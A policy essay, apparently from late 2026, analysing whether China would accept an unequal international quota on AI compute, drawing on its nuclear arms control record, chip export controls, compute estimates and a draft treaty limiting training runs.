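China has accepted no comparable limit on its own weapons since it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Almost all the evidence that it will accept limits that require it to give up something significant comes from a five-year period when the Cold War had just ended, the superpowers were cutting their arsenals, and China was repairing its reputation after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

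*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* argues that Chinese leaders moved toward arms control mainly because they believed the other nuclear powers were coming round to their view of nuclear weapons. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won. A 1991 treaty made deep cuts in long-range weapons, and that year the United States also withdrew its nuclear artillery and bombs from South Korea. By 1996 Chinese officials thought the superpowers had more or less met the conditions of China's 1982 offer. The United States later turned against arms control, which taught them that Congress or a new president could undo what an American negotiator had signed.

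China's view of how many nuclear weapons are enough has changed most under Xi, who took power in 2012. Lewis expected in 2004 that, if American forces became too threatening, China would at first target their vulnerable command and intelligence systems instead of copying American deployments. As late as 2019 it was reasonable to write that China had not begun a major nuclear build-up. Wu now counts 320 new missile silos in three fields, and in 2021 China reportedly tested a weapon that enters orbit for part of its flight, which could evade early-warning radars. These forces may still be only for retaliation, as Beijing says. But a government that thinks it needs several times as many warheads as before will give up much more if it accepts a freeze.

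Outside pressure has weakened as well. In 1996 Tokyo could hold up loans that Beijing wanted, but China is now one of the world's largest lenders. Specialists also have less contact with each other. American and Chinese weapons laboratories ran joint projects in the 1990s, until Congress cut them back, and in 2019 the Pentagon stopped funding the semi-official dialogues that had trained many Chinese arms control experts. In 1995 an ambassador apparently persuaded his government to drop its position on the NPT, but Zhao (2020) described a centralised system in which arms control experts were scattered and had little voice, so that talks would gain momentum only with the top leadership's blessing. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) wrote that Chinese officials were saying with growing clarity that the two countries must stabilise their political relationship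 before they addressed nuclear issues.

China has kept some of its older policy. It still has a nuclear testing moratorium, admits chemical weapons inspectors and promises not to use nuclear weapons first. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) describes one tradition running through the whole period, in which China protects military modernisation, puts capability ahead of reassurance and keeps a great deal secret. On that reading, China was not especially fond of arms control even in the 1990s, and signed agreements when it had to give up little.

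Wu's reading explains China's record better than the idea that Xi reversed a cooperative policy, because China tested until the last moment in 1996 and has never ratified the test ban. But what China would have to give up has changed so much since the 1990s that the decade is a poor guide to which new limits it would accept. It is a better guide to whether China would keep agreements it had already signed. Wu calls limits on capability unrealistic for now, since Chinese forces are still far smaller than American and Russian ones. Zhao wrote in 2020 that even a symbolic endorsement of arms control by Xi would help to start a debate inside China. Xi came close to giving such an endorsement at Shenzhen in November 2026, but he was endorsing a dialogue about risks that does not cover numerical limits.

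## What an unequal AI compute quota would ask of China

No nuclear treaty has capped China at a lower number than its rivals, but a compute quota based on present holdings would. How much China would lose by accepting such a quota depends on how far behind it is, and even more on whether it is catching up.

### Compute held and compute made

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of a single H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimated in April that the United States had 9 to 12 times as much compute as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, used a ratio of 9 to 1 in October.

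Other ways of counting give smaller gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace where chips have gone since 2022, and finds that 72 per cent of the compute went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of 7 to 1. American companies probably own part of the remaining 18 per cent, so a count by owner would give a higher ratio. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025. This ratio is only 3 to 1 because the paper counted slow chips the same as fast ones.

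ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese manufacturers made about 900,000 of these, legal imports supplied 460,000 and smugglers 450,000. Chinese companies rent the largest share, just over a million, in foreign data centres, many of them in South-East Asia. China's total is therefore about 1.8 million if a quota covers only the chips on its territory, and about 2.8 million if it covers all the compute that China uses.

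The gap in yearly production is much wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's chips are about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's, so Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute. The comparison leaves out other makers on both sides, and Nvidia sells worldwide. Still, if China had to rely on its own factories, the ratio of holdings would probably drift from about 10 to 1 towards 25 to 1 as its imported chips wore out.

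A 9 to 1 lead in compute speeds up American research by less than a factor of nine. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, and that this might speed up its research by a factor of only 1.9, because researchers cannot run every experiment in parallel. The lead matters more for using AI, because the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces.

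CSIS argued that a country's total compute matters less than how much it can gather for one laboratory, and that China could match the largest American training runs by pooling its chips. Newer evidence makes this look harder. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei data centre campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. It estimates that the campus has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

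### How American export controls already limit China

The United States holds down Chinese compute by restricting sales of chips and of the machines that make them. The machines probably matter more in the long run. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack circuits as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce its own until after 2030. Huawei also depends on foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that without them, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects a similar fall, from 5 per cent in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, even assuming that Huawei doubles its chip production every year.

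US rules on chip sales to China have changed often. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred Nvidia's best chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections between chips. Washington barred those a year later. Nvidia then sold China the much slower H20 until April 2025. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which is about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. A rule from January 2026 caps Chinese purchases at half the number sold in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the cap could allow sales of 2 million chips, which would more than double the compute inside China.

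China does not seem to have used this allowance. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April, but in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending the American rules at the time. If he is right, Beijing is giving up compute now to depend less on American suppliers later, and it would probably object more to a limit on its chip factories than to a limit on its chips.

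Smuggling has weakened the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, about five times the Inner Mongolia campus's power capacity for computing. Washington tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026 to cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent compute.

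China already has a smaller share of AI compute, but it never agreed to this and evades the limits where it can. A treaty quota at the same level would require China to consent to the smaller share and stop evading the limits.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would apply the same limits to every country that joined. The researchers want the United States and China to lead it.

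The main limit is on the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. Developers may keep using models they have already trained but may not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

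To enforce these limits, the draft requires each country to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared building open to inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to list these clusters and would have to update the list every 90 days.

The draft does not set national shares, so the United States could keep ten times as many chips as China. One clause lets the treaty's council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to replacements and "modest expansion", which would make it hard for any country to catch up quickly. Another requires the council's unanimous approval for sales of chip-making machines, so the United States could keep blocking sales of the machines China needs.

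China would gain from other parts of the draft. The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so China would be among the privileged members of an unequal treaty, as it is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft also presumes that members may sell each other AI chips, which would reverse much of current American policy, though inspectors would track every chip.

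Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for inventories and numerical limits. They do not copy its ratios, which allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

### Proposals that do set national amounts

Most proposals to give countries different amounts of compute have been US export rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that capped the number of advanced chips each country in a middle tier could import. The tier included countries as varied as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). China was not in the tier because Washington already barred it from buying such chips. The Trump administration later withdrew the framework.

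John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed that the United States sell advanced chips to China only while total American compute is at least ten times the Chinese total. Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept a lead of 8 or 9 to 1. They also want the United States to sell only chips that match the best ones China makes in large numbers.

Neither proposal would limit American compute. Washington alone would set, measure and enforce the ratio, which would be difficult to measure. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. A treaty would need a count that both governments trusted, so China would have to let foreigners inspect its chips.

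### What a halt would cost

The simplest quota would freeze each country's compute at its present level. If the United States had 100 units and China had 10, the ratio would still be 10 to 1 five years later.

Without a halt, the outcome depends on how fast each country's compute grows. If American compute doubles every year and Chinese compute triples, the United States will have 200 units after one year and China 30. After three years they will have 800 and 270, and after about 5.7 years they will each have about 5,100.

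The general formula is:

years to parity = ln(R) ÷ ln(gC/gU)

If the United States starts with R times China's compute, and Chinese and American compute grow by factors of gC and gU each year, the American lead after t years is R ÷ (gC/gU)^t. Parity comes when this ratio equals 1, at t = ln R ÷ ln(gC/gU). If the United States starts with 10 times China's compute, and Chinese compute triples each year while American compute doubles, parity takes 2.303 ÷ 0.405, or 5.7 years.

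In this formula, the time to parity depends far more on growth than on the present gap. Parity takes 4.8 years from a starting ratio of 7 to 1 and 6.1 years from 12 to 1. If China's yearly growth factor is 25 per cent higher than the American one, instead of 50 per cent higher, parity takes about 10 years. If the factors are equal, the gap never closes, and if China's is lower, the gap widens.

Forecasts do not support the 5.7-year figure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute, measured by power draw, will rise from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031. If the American share stays constant, China would gain about 6 per cent a year on the United States and, at that rate, would take about 37 years to close a gap of 10 to 1.

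China may be falling further behind this year. Huawei's 1.5 million chips, each about half as fast as an H100, will add 750,000 H100-equivalents. If smugglers bring in another 312,000 or so, ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025, the stock inside China will grow by a factor of roughly 1.6. That leaves out smaller Chinese manufacturers, but even doubling the additions would give a factor of only 2.2. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

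If these figures are right, a halt would help China by stopping the United States from pulling further ahead. Chinese planners may not believe the figures, though. Huawei has published plans for chips seven times as fast within two generations, and China could obtain foreign machines or build its own sooner than outsiders expect. Planners who expect to catch up in six years would see a halt as giving up the chance of parity.

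A halt would also require an inventory on the day it starts. China would have to either declare the chips it obtained in breach of American law or omit them, and omitting them would lower its quota but leave it with a hidden reserve. ChinaTalk's highest estimate of Chinese compute is 2.7 times its lowest, so China's quota would vary just as much depending on which estimate was used. The treaty would have to count computing speed instead of the number of chips. Otherwise, the United States could replace its old chips with much faster ones while China was still making slow ones.

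AI would keep improving even if compute were held constant, which is why the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by two thirds every year. If that continued, in about two years China could do with 10 units of compute what takes 100 today. The United States would benefit from better methods too, so China would improve without closing the gap.

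### Equal caps, a schedule and a ceiling on training

Under an equal cap of 100 units, the United States would have to stop growing at once, while China could grow until it matched it. If China's compute tripled every year, it would catch up in 2.1 years, compared with 5.7 years without a treaty. If it grew by 50 per cent a year, catching up under the cap would take 5.7 years. A cap at China's present 10 units would require the United States to scrap nine tenths of its compute, and a cap far above 100 would let the United States keep its lead for longer.

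Equal caps would also be much less useful to China if export controls stayed in place, because a right to 100 units is of little use to a country that cannot make or buy the chips. China would therefore have reason to ask for the controls to end as part of the deal. If the United States agreed, it would give up both its lead and its means of restoring it.

A converging schedule would start with unequal quotas and narrow the gap on fixed dates. If the treaty held the United States at 100 units, started China at 10 and halved the ratio between them every two years, China's quota would rise to 20 after two years, 40 after four and 80 after six, and reach 100 after about 6.6 years. China would accept less at first, but the treaty itself would promise equality by a certain date. Most of China's gains would come late, so it would risk a future American government withdrawing before they arrived.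 The United States would risk giving China legal cover to build up and then seeing it leave once it was equal.

A common ceiling on training runs would not limit how much compute each country holds. Under the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft, China's smaller total would hardly matter for training. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach it, so 1,000 would need about 12 days, and China has the equivalent of 1.8 million. The United States would lose the advantage of its giant clusters in training new models, but it would keep its advantage in running models and any lead in the models it had already trained, which Parrack puts at a few months of research. If the ceiling were so high that only the largest American data centres could reach it, China would give up nothing until it could build such data centres itself.

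The table shows what the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be after five years, starting from 10 to 1. American compute doubles every year in both columns unless the treaty stops it.

| Design | If Chinese compute triples every year | If Chinese compute grows by half every year |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.3 | 42 |
| Halt at present holdings | 10 | 10 |
| Equal caps at the present American level | 1 | 1.3 |
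| Schedule that halves the ratio every two years | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| One ceiling on training runs | 1.3 | 42 |

The halt is the worst of these for China if its compute triples every year, but much better than no treaty if its compute grows by half a year. Equal caps and the schedule would stop American growth, so they would leave China close to parity in both cases and require the United States to give up the most.

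### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China now discuss AI risks, but their agreements so far do not cover compute. Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The two countries were to hold their next exchange by November, and they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel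 for, or what each side would have to tell the other.

The White House quickly limited the scope of the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A compute treaty with inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that position, whatever shares it gave the two countries.

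In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and discussed military uses of AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to compute.

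Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed a treaty limit on compute, equal or unequal. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

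## What the record predicts about a smaller quota

Nobody has yet seen Beijing respond to a proposed limit on compute. McGuire gave the most fully argued forecast of how it would respond shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. He led AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department.

### McGuire's forecast

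According to McGuire, the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about shared dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a biological weapon. He put China about eight months behind in AI and thought its leaders expected to close the gap. He argues that they therefore treat talks on AI safety as a way to get the American technology they need. His main evidence is the two countries' first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

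McGuire also argues that Beijing would regard any agreement limiting its AI as arms control, which it has long refused to negotiate seriously with Washington. He thinks China's history makes it more reluctant, because its leaders have no memory of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. American and Soviet leaders came close to nuclear war then, and nine months later they had signed a hotline agreement and the partial test ban.

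McGuire concludes that China will not accept an effective agreement while it believes it can catch up and does not fear American retaliation for cheating. He would rather widen the American lead than wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, or let China catch up and hope that it then behaves well. He estimates that stricter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects Chinese leaders would welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on the United States if they saw the gap growing fast and thought American AI threatened their security. He also expects they would comply, for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

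The 2025 white paper on arms control by China's State Council Information Office partly supports McGuire's claim that Beijing would think of AI limits as arms control. It has a section on AI, but that section covers only military uses, whereas a compute quota would also limit banks, hospitals and online shops.

### How well it fits the nuclear cases

China's refusals in 1963 and since 2019 fit McGuire's forecast, because both times China was building quickly and expected its position to improve. Its signing of a test ban in 1996 fits badly. China was still far behind, as it had been when it refused a test ban in 1963, but its designers had finished the tests they most needed. China had not caught up with the American total or given up on doing so, because its leaders had never tried to match it. China can therefore come to accept a limit because it has enough, a possibility that McGuire does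 not discuss.

The nuclear cases give even less support to the idea that a frightened China would accept limits. In 1963 the United States had more than 25,000 warheads and China had none, yet China refused to join the test ban treaty and built the bomb. After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, China eventually responded with more missiles and warheads. China joined arms control agreements in the 1990s, when the superpowers were disarming and the threat to China was shrinking.

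China had a nuclear crisis of its own in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and in October China's leaders dispersed from Beijing. They reopened border talks with Moscow and sought better relations with Washington, but they accepted no limit on their weapons. McGuire also exaggerates the importance of the Cuban crisis, since Washington and Moscow had already suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961.

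McGuire could reply that a frightened China could build the weapons it needed in the 1960s but may be unable to build enough compute now. If export controls keep China from making enough chips, it cannot win the race and would gain from stopping it. The growth rates in the previous section support this, since a halt helps China whenever its compute grows more slowly than America's. His forecast that China would accept is therefore sensible, but it has no precedent.

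It also requires export controls to widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which they may not do. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington was tightening the controls. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026, and that Beijing called the charge groundless. McGuire counters that the controls hurt more each year, because training and running the best models takes ever more chips. But if Chinese developers stay only a few months behind by copying, their government will not be frightened enough to negotiate.

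A frightened government could also turn to sabotage or force instead of negotiating. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has for sabotage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made, if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. In a fictional scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), China threatens war over an American breakthrough. Washington then accepts a deal that puts most of the monitoring in the United States, because China has so little compute to monitor. The scenario illustrates how fear could produce limits that fall mainly on the stronger country.

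### Analysts who expect something else

Some American hawks predict the opposite of McGuire. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China strongly wants AI arms control. They say China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind, and that it expects to cheat while American courts make American companies obey.

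The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because China has long favoured rules that constrain the leader while resisting limits on itself. In 1982 it asked the superpowers to halve their arsenals first, and in 2026 it urged Washington to keep to New START's limits while enlarging its own forces. The charge of cheating is harder to assess, because Dodge and Hochberg take their Chinese examples from trade and technology, and their arms control examples from Germany after 1919 and the Soviet Union. China's own arms control record includes 701 chemical inspections and a disputed accusation of secret nuclear testing.

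*Before parity* argues from nuclear history that Beijing will not hold credible talks on control until it has comparable capabilities. This assumes that China will behave as the Soviet Union did. Many Chinese experts apparently agree, but the test ban is again an exception.

On the podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, where McGuire was the guest, Mallaby gave a more hopeful view after visiting China. He said the people he met there, including academics and the heads of AI companies, were seriously debating how to keep models under human control. He also thinks Washington misjudged China on climate change, because China went on to build electric cars and solar panels on a huge scale. McGuire replied that China still burns more coal every year. Mallaby would offer Beijing a joint role in controlling the spread of AI, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. McGuire pointed out that China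 did not join that treaty until 1992.

Chinese specialists are divided in a different way. In *MAD problem* (2026), an article in The Economist, Tong Zhao says that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country, and that the "unequal treaties" still make officials wary of deals that might slow China down or lock it into second-tier status. The article also quotes Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, telling an audience in the US Capitol that "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. All three could be right, because Zhao is describing how officials would react to a deal, while Xue and Yi are describing what they would like.

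Other Chinese writers ask whether an agreement needs trust first. An essay in China-US Focus argues that Western governments tend to see trust as something that rules and inspections can build, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a condition for starting. The essay adds that AI is changing this, because an out-of-control AI system could harm people across borders. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a US–China alert system for AI incidents would not require strategic trust, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. A quota with foreign inspectors would require much more than the phone line he was describing.

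In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that McGuire is wrong to treat the talks as an arms control negotiation in which each side makes concessions in return for the other's restraint. They prefer parallel action, in which each government does what it thinks sensible and tells the other about it. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's moratorium on nuclear tests is a close equivalent. Parallel action fits China's past behavior, but it is unlikely to produce a quota, since neither government would cut its compute without knowing that the other had.

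### The nearest nuclear case for each design

The quota designs in the previous section resemble different nuclear cases, so the predictions differ. The confidence levels are judgements, and "fairly high" means the opposite outcome would be a real surprise.

| Design | Nearest case | Predicted response from China | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent smaller quota, written into the treaty | None for China | Refuse | Fairly high |
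| Halt at present holdings | Three-way warhead limits | Refuse while it expects to catch up | Moderate |
| Limit on making new chips | Fissile material cut-off | Support in principle, but keep building | Moderate |
| One ceiling on training runs | Comprehensive test ban | Sign once it has the models it needs, then delay ratification | Low to moderate |
| Two classes of member | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Join if it is in the upper class | Moderate |
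| Equal caps at the American level | New START, if China had joined | Support, and ask for an end to export controls | Moderate |
| Smaller quota that rises to equality | The offer of 1982 | Negotiate, with demands for early gains | Low |

The prediction about a permanent smaller quota rests only on China's motives. China wants more compute and is sensitive about its rank. Other countries pressed it to give way over the test ban, but they probably would not do so over a quota. Beijing has been gathering support from developing countries for its own approach to AI, and in July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 members, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. In September Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council against using safety as a pretext for denying countries technology.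 Most developing countries wanted China to stop testing in 1996, but many of them share its complaint about chips.

In the 1922 naval treaty, Japan accepted a lower limit on warships than Britain and the United States. The treaty held for more than a decade, partly because those two countries had promised Japan not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* cites Japan's 1934 decision to leave as a warning against signing anything, but the treaty's duration suggests that a country may accept a smaller quota for a while if stronger states make concessions in return.

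The prediction about a halt depends on what Chinese planners believe about China's own growth. In May 2026 China was refusing to discuss its warhead numbers with American negotiators, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), yet at that month's summit it agreed to a dialogue on AI. It would probably reject a freeze on chips, as it does one on warheads, unless it concluded that the United States was increasing its lead.

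A ceiling on training runs, such as the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would set the same limit for every country, as the test ban does. But when China signed the test ban in 1996, its designers already had a set of light warheads that worked. AI developers have no similar stopping point, because a model that is good enough this year may look poor the next. China might therefore keep postponing its signature, so confidence that it would accept the ceiling is lower than the similar terms suggest.

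China's view of the two-class design would depend on who is in the upper class. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that fail an international agency's checks. China would probably see an American-led version of this agreement as export controls under another name.

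Mallaby's version treats China better. He wants the two countries to agree to restrict powerful open models, which anyone can download and modify, and to impose the same rule on everyone else. China would have the same rank it has under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would give up more than it did when it joined in 1992, because its companies publish almost all their models openly. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

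China has already accepted AI rules without numerical limits. McGuire thought the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was probably unique, because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Six months later, according to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi reached the Shenzhen agreement on military AI. McGuire was only partly wrong, since both armed forces can still use as much AI as they like with a person in the loop.

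### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

China could stop nuclear testing while it was behind because a small arsenal can deter a large one. Nobody has identified an amount of compute that would be enough in the same way. With more compute, a country can train better models and run more copies of them, and China's government has never named a minimum that it needs. If no amount is enough, China may never be as ready to accept a compute limit as it was to accept the test ban.

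Mallaby, however, thinks how quickly companies and armies adopt AI may matter more than a lead of three to six months. *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubted its control over the most advanced models, it might settle for good-enough AI in industry and the military. If Chinese leaders thought this way, they could accept a limit on training more easily than one on total compute, because spreading AI through an economy takes many chips.

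Compute, unlike warheads, also earns money, so a cap on it could slow a country's whole economy, while a cap on warheads saves the government money. *MAD problem* reports that Chinese experts tend to see AI as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". This matters because China has always defended civilian nuclear technology as a right, even while it supported limits on weapons.

The 2025 white paper shows how Beijing would argue against a smaller quota. It accuses "a handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of non-proliferation. It also objects to the abuse of export controls and of the concept of national security, and in its section on military AI China promises to work to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". China, which counts itself as a developing country, has taken its case against such restrictions to the United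 Nations. The General Assembly has adopted a Chinese-backed resolution on the right to technology for peaceful purposes three times since 2021. Beijing would see a smaller compute quota as the kind of restriction it has been campaigning against.

China does not always hold to such arguments. In 1996 it gave up its demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, but it lost little by doing so, whereas its companies depend on data centres. The white paper suggests that China may be open to a deal, since it objects to rules that a few countries impose on others and supports steps that are "acceptable to all parties". China also runs its own controls on exports with military uses, so it does not object to every restriction on technology.

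*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that gives two other differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies are building AI. This probably matters less in China, where the Communist Party can overrule a company more easily than Washington can. AI also changes much faster. China signed a test ban 32 years after its first nuclear test, and a treaty limiting compute would have to settle its numbers in a small fraction of that time.

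Of the differences between compute and nuclear weapons, the one that most favours a quota is that other countries can restrict China's chip supply. No foreign government could have stopped China's bomb in 1963 without a war, so the test ban could only restrict China. The United States and its allies control the best chips and the machines that make them, so a compute treaty could offer China more compute than it has. If the United States has 100 units and China has 10, a quota of 20, with a right to buy the chips to fill it, would double China's compute while still leaving it below the United States. None of the nuclear cases offered China a similar bargain.

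Beijing has shown some interest in this kind of trade. According to *MAD problem*, Chinese officials in Geneva refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls, and Roytburg lists easing the controls among Xi's main requests in September 2026. But Beijing's apparent reluctance to buy American H200 chips suggests that it would value access to chip-making machines more than access to chips. It would also worry that a future American president could cut off either one. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the November curbs on AI chips as a test of the US-China truce.

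Washington may not want the trade. McGuire and the Brookings commentators MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about the purpose of the talks, but all three want to keep export controls out of them. McGuire argues that if China had plenty of chips, it would catch up, and the United States would then have to rely on China's goodwill.

Unlike a warhead in storage, AI could also harm the country that builds it. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that governments must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and many similar statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. If Xi came to believe that a race could end badly for China even if it won, he would see a quota as protecting his country as well as restricting it.

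MIRI, which campaigns for a treaty, chose the statements because they seemed promising, but none of them accepts a limit on Chinese compute. They resemble China's support for a fissile material treaty, which has not required it to give anything up. *MAD problem* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, who thinks Chinese officials express such worries "to make the Americans look bad". His view has some support, since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April without safeguards that are common in American laboratories.

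### How far six cases can take a forecast

The predictions above draw on six nuclear cases, and China accepted only two of the limits, both between 1992 and 1996. One more case could change these predictions. If China had declared a halt to plutonium production in the 1990s, for example, its refusals would look much more like exceptions. The two acceptances are also not independent, because the same diplomats and the same wish to repair China's reputation were behind both.

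China's motives are the hardest part to establish. Private records from 1963 and the 1990s help explain its nuclear decisions, but there are no comparable records for compute. Chinese officials who complain about export controls may be stating a real condition or an opening bargaining position. American officials could learn more by using the new AI dialogue to propose that the two countries exchange rough chip inventories, with no limits attached. A flat refusal would suggest that Beijing objects to having its chips counted, and a counter-offer would show what it wants in return.

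The nuclear record also covers only one part of Chinese diplomacy, and China has accepted openly unequal terms elsewhere. When it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it let other members treat it as a non-market economy in anti-dumping cases for 15 years, which made it easier for them to tax its exports. It has about 6 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, while the United States has about 16 per cent. China complains about this and asks for a larger share, but it has remained a member.

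In both organisations China got something it badly wanted, and the unequal terms either had an end date or were open to revision. China would be more likely to accept a compute quota with those features than the nuclear cases suggest. But Beijing might think that a low compute quota would weaken its armed forces, which a low vote share in the IMF does not do.
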